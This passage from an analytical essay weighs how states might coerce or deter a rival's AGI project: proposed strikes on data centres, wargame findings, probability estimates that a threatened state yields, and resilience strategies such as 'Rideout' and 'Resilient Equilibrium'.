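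Shortly before Trump and Xi met that September, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considered how the United States might keep China from reaching AGI first. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he wanted the government to assess diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military strikes on Chinese data centres as responses to a surprise breakthrough that put China close to AGI or let it get there first. He said agencies should work out in advance what intelligence would justify such action, and planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

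The report shows that a mainstream analyst considers strikes worth planning for, but the report is not American policy, and a feasibility study might conclude that strikes would fail. William Hartung, an arms analyst, said it would be reckless to bomb Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future. Stokes's proposal is also mostly about brute force, since a strike to prevent AGI doesn't require first demanding that China stop. China could still respond to such discussions by dispersing its data centres, which would make a later halt harder to verify.

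### What players do in games

Since no state has tried to halt a rival's AI project by force, researchers have used games to study how one might respond. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers observed that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

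In Abecassis's small sample of tabletop exercises, sabotage likewise slowed both sides' projects without stopping them. But the organisers or a referee must decide how much damage sabotage does, and if the organisers assume that developers can recover from an attack, the projects will survive whatever the players do. The players' refusal to give up after being sabotaged is more useful evidence, although they weren't risking their lives or careers.

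RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take, and what stabilises or destabilises the competition. RAND presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. This caution is sensible, because games can reveal a possibility nobody had considered but can't establish how often real governments would choose it.

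### Whether the threatened state gives way

For a case in which China threatens an American project, Delaney estimated a 70 percent chance that China would fear losing nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

That is the chance of the whole sequence, starting from today. If China had already carried out effective attacks, the relevant figure would be the last one, 60 percent. By the same estimates, there is about a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not give way. Two in five effective attacks would fail in this way, and some might lead to a much larger war.

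Delaney suggests that American leaders might slow down to avoid a nuclear war, because China might show restraint too, and because they could say they were acting on their own safety concerns. But he notes that hawks might win the argument in Washington by calling any concession weak. American companies might also continue in hardened underground data centres or spread their training over many sites. Delaney thinks this would be difficult because AI computing is now concentrated and fairly easy to damage, and building defences would give China time to catch up.

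Delaney's 60 percent estimate for the last step is an informed guess, and the historical record suggests a lower figure. Using the 41 percent success rate in Sechser's data instead would cut Delaney's total from 25 to about 17 percent, and using the more strictly defined 20 percent rate for nuclear-armed states would cut it to about 8 percent. But few of those threats were between major powers, and none offered the target a matching halt to AI development. Delaney may be right that these differences make yielding more likely.

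The steps also affect one another. If China expects the United States to fight back, it is less likely to attack. If American leaders expect China to attack and expect to back down themselves, they may decide not to race, and the threat would have worked without a public confrontation. The threat may instead lead them to continue the project in secret.

A shared danger might also make yielding easier. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory to model the race between states and found that growing risks of misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. B might therefore be more willing to stop if it feared its own project as well as A's attack.

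### Resilience instead of threats

Some analysts would rather prepare for a rival's progress than try to stop it. Frelinger and Mueller named their "Rideout" strategy after an idea from nuclear planning. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, they explain that in the 1950s each superpower feared a disarming surprise attack, but by the late 1960s both had arsenals that could survive one. Leaders no longer had to respond immediately, and crises became less intense. The two want the United States to become similarly resilient during the transition to AGI by protecting its AI industry and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They do not intend the strategy to win the race or slow it.

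Resilience would make A's decision less urgent. If A could withstand whatever B's next model made possible, it could wait for better evidence and set a later deadline, or not demand a halt at all. If B pursued resilience, its project would be harder to sabotage, and A would have to rely more on punishment.

Mazarr proposes a more direct alternative to coercion, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep up in AI, make its society harder to damage, and preserve the ability to retaliate after an attack. Mazarr considers this ability to retaliate the true source of stability in the Cold War. He thinks the sabotage proposal wrongly relies on the constant possibility of striking first instead.

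If A promised not to interfere, it would give up its most direct way to enforce a halt. That would be worthwhile if AI advances gradually and the main dangers are terrorism, accidents and other separate incidents, as Mazarr expects. But it would be a mistake if B might soon lose control of a superintelligence, because A's hardened power grid might not protect it from such a system. The disagreement about threats is therefore largely about how suddenly the danger could arrive.

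B could also try to make its project less frightening to A. Mueller lists reassurance and rewards, along with protection and threats of retaliation, as ways to avert an attack. For instance, B might share the technology or let A observe its work. Mueller thinks such benefits work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, so that A would lose them by attacking. But he warns that a reputation changes slowly and that a rival tends to judge actions more than words. Visits to one laboratory are unlikely to reassure A if B is also building data centres underground.

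Measures that protect B's project can make it harder for B to reassure A later that the project has stopped. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that nobody can destroy it in a first strike. But if B did this and later agreed to a halt, A would have far more sites to check and less reason to believe it had found them all. Spare capacity and better cyber defences at known sites would protect B without creating this problem.
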